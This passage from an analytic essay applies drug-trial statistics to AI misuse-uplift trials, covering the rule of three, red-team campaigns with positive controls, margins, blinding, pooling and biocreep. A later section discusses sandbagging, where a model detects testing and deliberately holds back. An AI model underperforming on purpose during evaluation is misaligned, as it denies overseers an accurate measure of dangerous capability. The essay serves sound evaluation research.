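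The mathematics is simple, as Kaur acknowledges, and the choice to compare with a model half as bad is somewhat arbitrary. Comparing with a perfectly safe model instead moves the boundary only to about 0.7 in 100,000. The 3/n bound still holds below the boundary, but it may be too high to help. After 100,000 clean trials the true rate could be 3 in 100,000, and a model that received a million such requests could answer 30 of them.

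Test writers often produce many variations on a few templates, so the trials are not independent. If 299 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would be equivalent to about 88 independent prompts, and the bound would rise from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

Adversaries cause a deeper problem because the rule of three bounds the failure rate only on prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Unlike patients taking a drug, attackers search for the prompts that cause a failure, and they can share the ones they find. A model could fail on one narrow kind of request that the test never sampled and that makes up nearly all of the real attacks. Even an unskilled attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at a failure rate of 1% has a 63% chance of at least one success.

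Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real conversations and found little resemblance. That may be harmless, since the test prompts are supposed to look like attacks. The relevant comparison is with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

Skilled attackers working for the developer can provide better evidence than long lists of prompts. Suppose a team's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them if the unsafe model failed once in a thousand tries. If the team also succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failed campaign is much weaker evidence of safety. To learn its success rate, the team needs a positive control, a model already known to have the dangerous ability.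 Moxifloxacin serves this purpose in QT studies. Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes its attackers' success rate.

### What carries over from drug trials

Fixing the margin in advance takes no extra work. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial started and their statistical plan before anyone knew the results, but the plan was to look for uplift and had no margin. They lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial had ended, but they were still blinded, so they could not have known which group the change would favour. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state which results would rule a capability in or out, and whether they registered in advance what would prove their conclusions wrong. A margin fixed in advance meets both requests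 with a single number.

Blinded grading also transfers well from drug trials to AI trials. In Hong's trial, two couriers not involved in the assessment collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together before anyone measured them. Participants knew whether they had AI, as patients know their treatment in an open-label drug trial. The graders used instruments and sequences and did not depend on a doctor to suspect an event, so unreported events were much less of a worry.

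A developer that could see the success counts during a trial would be tempted to stop when they looked good, so repeated looks would need the same correction as in a drug trial. An eight-week AI trial has little need for interim looks. If a trial recruited for two years, though, the developer would want early results to help decide on a release, and the arguments for a firewall would fully apply.

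Pooling trials could supply the missing participants. Thirteen trials the size of Hong's would have about 2,000 people in total. Investigators would have to agree on tasks and pass marks beforehand, and compare people with and without AI within each trial before combining the results. Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to keep secure registers of studies, which would make pooling easier. But the trials would test different models, and if most of the data came from older, weaker models, the pooled result would understate the uplift from the newest one.

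Researchers disagree about how strict the evidence should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the bar at P < 0.005 for new claims that AI has an effect, because early false findings can mislead a young field. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an uplift at the usual 5% level has only about a 50% chance at the stricter level. When the ability is dangerous, this makes a real uplift easier to miss, and Vaccaro and colleagues argue for leniency because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. A margin test removes the conflict because the claim that needs strong evidence is that uplift is below the limit. The stricter bar then protects the public, but it makes the trial about 60% larger.

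### What does not carry over

Unlike a drug, an AI product can change during a trial. The treatment in Hong's trial changed twice in eight weeks, when OpenAI and Anthropic released new models and participants got access to them. The 2026 guidelines advise investigators to use one model version throughout a trial, which would make the result easier to interpret but tie it to a product that may soon be obsolete. The models that Hong and colleagues tested are now more than a year old. The diabetes trials took years, but their results still apply because people still take the drugs.

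Regulators can estimate how many extra heart attacks a risk ratio of 1.3 implies, because they know roughly how many people with diabetes have one each year. No comparable figure exists for catastrophic misuse, which is extremely rare or has never happened. Whether an uplift of 1.8 is tolerable depends on the baseline chance of such misuse, which the trial does not measure.

It also does not measure the harm itself. Investigators cannot ethically ask people to do the dangerous task, so they use a safe proxy task that they hope is similar. Hong's trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it gave people separate tasks instead of one continuous project. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to score tasks on many features, such as difficulty and the expertise required, then check whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. The idea is sensible but needs a stricter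 standard. In the main text they require a proxy to explain 25% of the variation in the target, but in the appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains about 6%. Nobody can check whether a proxy predicts uplift on the dangerous task itself.

The last gap is in choosing whom to test. The FDA could ask sponsors to enrol older and sicker patients because it knew who would take the drug, but nobody knows exactly who would misuse a model. Novices are an obvious group to study because there are so many of them. A small number of trained people might gain more from the same model, so a bound on uplift from testing only novices may not hold for them.

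### Weak prompting and models that hold back

A careless drug trial can make a harmful drug look safe, because patients who skip their pills pull the ratio toward 1.0. The same thing happens in an uplift trial when participants use the model badly. If a model doubles the success rate of anyone who uses it well, but only half of the participants do, the measured uplift is about 1.5. In a trial with 122 successes, that model would wrongly pass the 1.8 limit about one time in six, compared with less than one time in a hundred if everyone used it well.

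Hong's participants had four hours of training in using AI before the trial. Their use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (short pieces of text), and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could analyse them. Heavier users did no better on the one core task where the investigators could check, so more use would not necessarily have helped, though more skill might have. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

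Control participants who use AI can also dilute the difference. Four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to using it occasionally for study, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. As AI spreads into search engines and ordinary software, a control group without it will become harder to maintain and less realistic.

A sponsor that wanted to pass could exploit all this without breaking any rule, by giving people a plain chat window and little training. A regulator could respond with minimum standards, as it could for adherence in a drug trial. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest varying the features most likely to increase uplift, including training, extra tools and specialised versions of the model. The margin should apply to the strongest version that a misuser could realistically assemble. Their design also includes a third condition in which the AI works alone, which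 would show whether the people had limited the results. This condition suits written or computer tasks better than laboratory work.

Deliberate underperformance by the model, often called sandbagging, is harder to deal with. If a model recognises that it is being tested and holds back, every participant receives the weakened version, and adding participants only narrows the interval around the wrong estimate. Kaur makes the same point about prompts, since a single decision by the model to hold back limits what testers can learn from any number of them. A positive control doesn't solve this either, because the reference model may not hold back when the new one does. Hong and colleagues describe many wrong answers on the task that participants found hardest to get help with. They treat these as errors, which is the most likely explanation, but nobody can tell from a transcript alone whether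 a model could have done better. Finding out requires other work, such as training a copy of the model to perform the task as well as it can.

### Cheaper substitutes

Developers release models too often to run a large human trial on each, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting uplift from benchmarks. They would fit a regression to past trials to predict the uplift ratio from models' benchmark scores, then apply it to a new model's scores. Developers would keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passed a set threshold.

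The method depends on past trials, and there are few. Vaccaro and colleagues list about a dozen results from different tasks, several without a ratio. A forecast cannot be more precise than the trials behind it, and those differ by 40% for a single model. Benchmark scores may also be only weakly related to how well people perform with a model. Hong and colleagues chose models with strong scores on biology benchmarks, but the models did not measurably raise the number of people who finished. Developers could reasonably use a forecast to decide which models need a trial. To exclude a margin, they would need an upper bound on the prediction, and with the present data that bound would be far above the prediction.

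Another substitute is to compare the new model with one that is already on the market. Both groups in the trial use AI, and the developer has to show that the new model helps people at most, say, 1.3 times as much as the old one. Developers can do much of this comparison cheaply with computer tests, by giving both models the same thousands of questions. The comparison is also useful in practice, because a new model that is no more capable than one everybody can already use adds little risk.

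The released model's own uplift is uncertain, though. If it is like the models in Hong's trial, its uplift over the internet could be as high as 2.62. A new model whose upper confidence bound relative to the released model is just under 1.3 could then have an uplift over the internet of 2.62 × 1.3, or about 3.4, in the worst case. This calculation follows the fixed-margin method from trials of benefit, which uses the cautious end of both confidence intervals.

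Repeated comparisons can also drift, which Schumi and Wittes call biocreep. If each generation is 1.25 times as helpful to a misuser as the one before, every new model stays within a 1.3 limit, yet the fifth has about 2.4 times the uplift of the first. Anthropic's results on another task show the pattern on a small scale. Vaccaro and colleagues list ratios of 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 is only 8% higher than for Claude Opus 4, but 49% higher than for Claude Sonnet 3.7. A developer could avoid the drift by always comparing with the same old model, or with people who have no AI, while investigators can still find such people.
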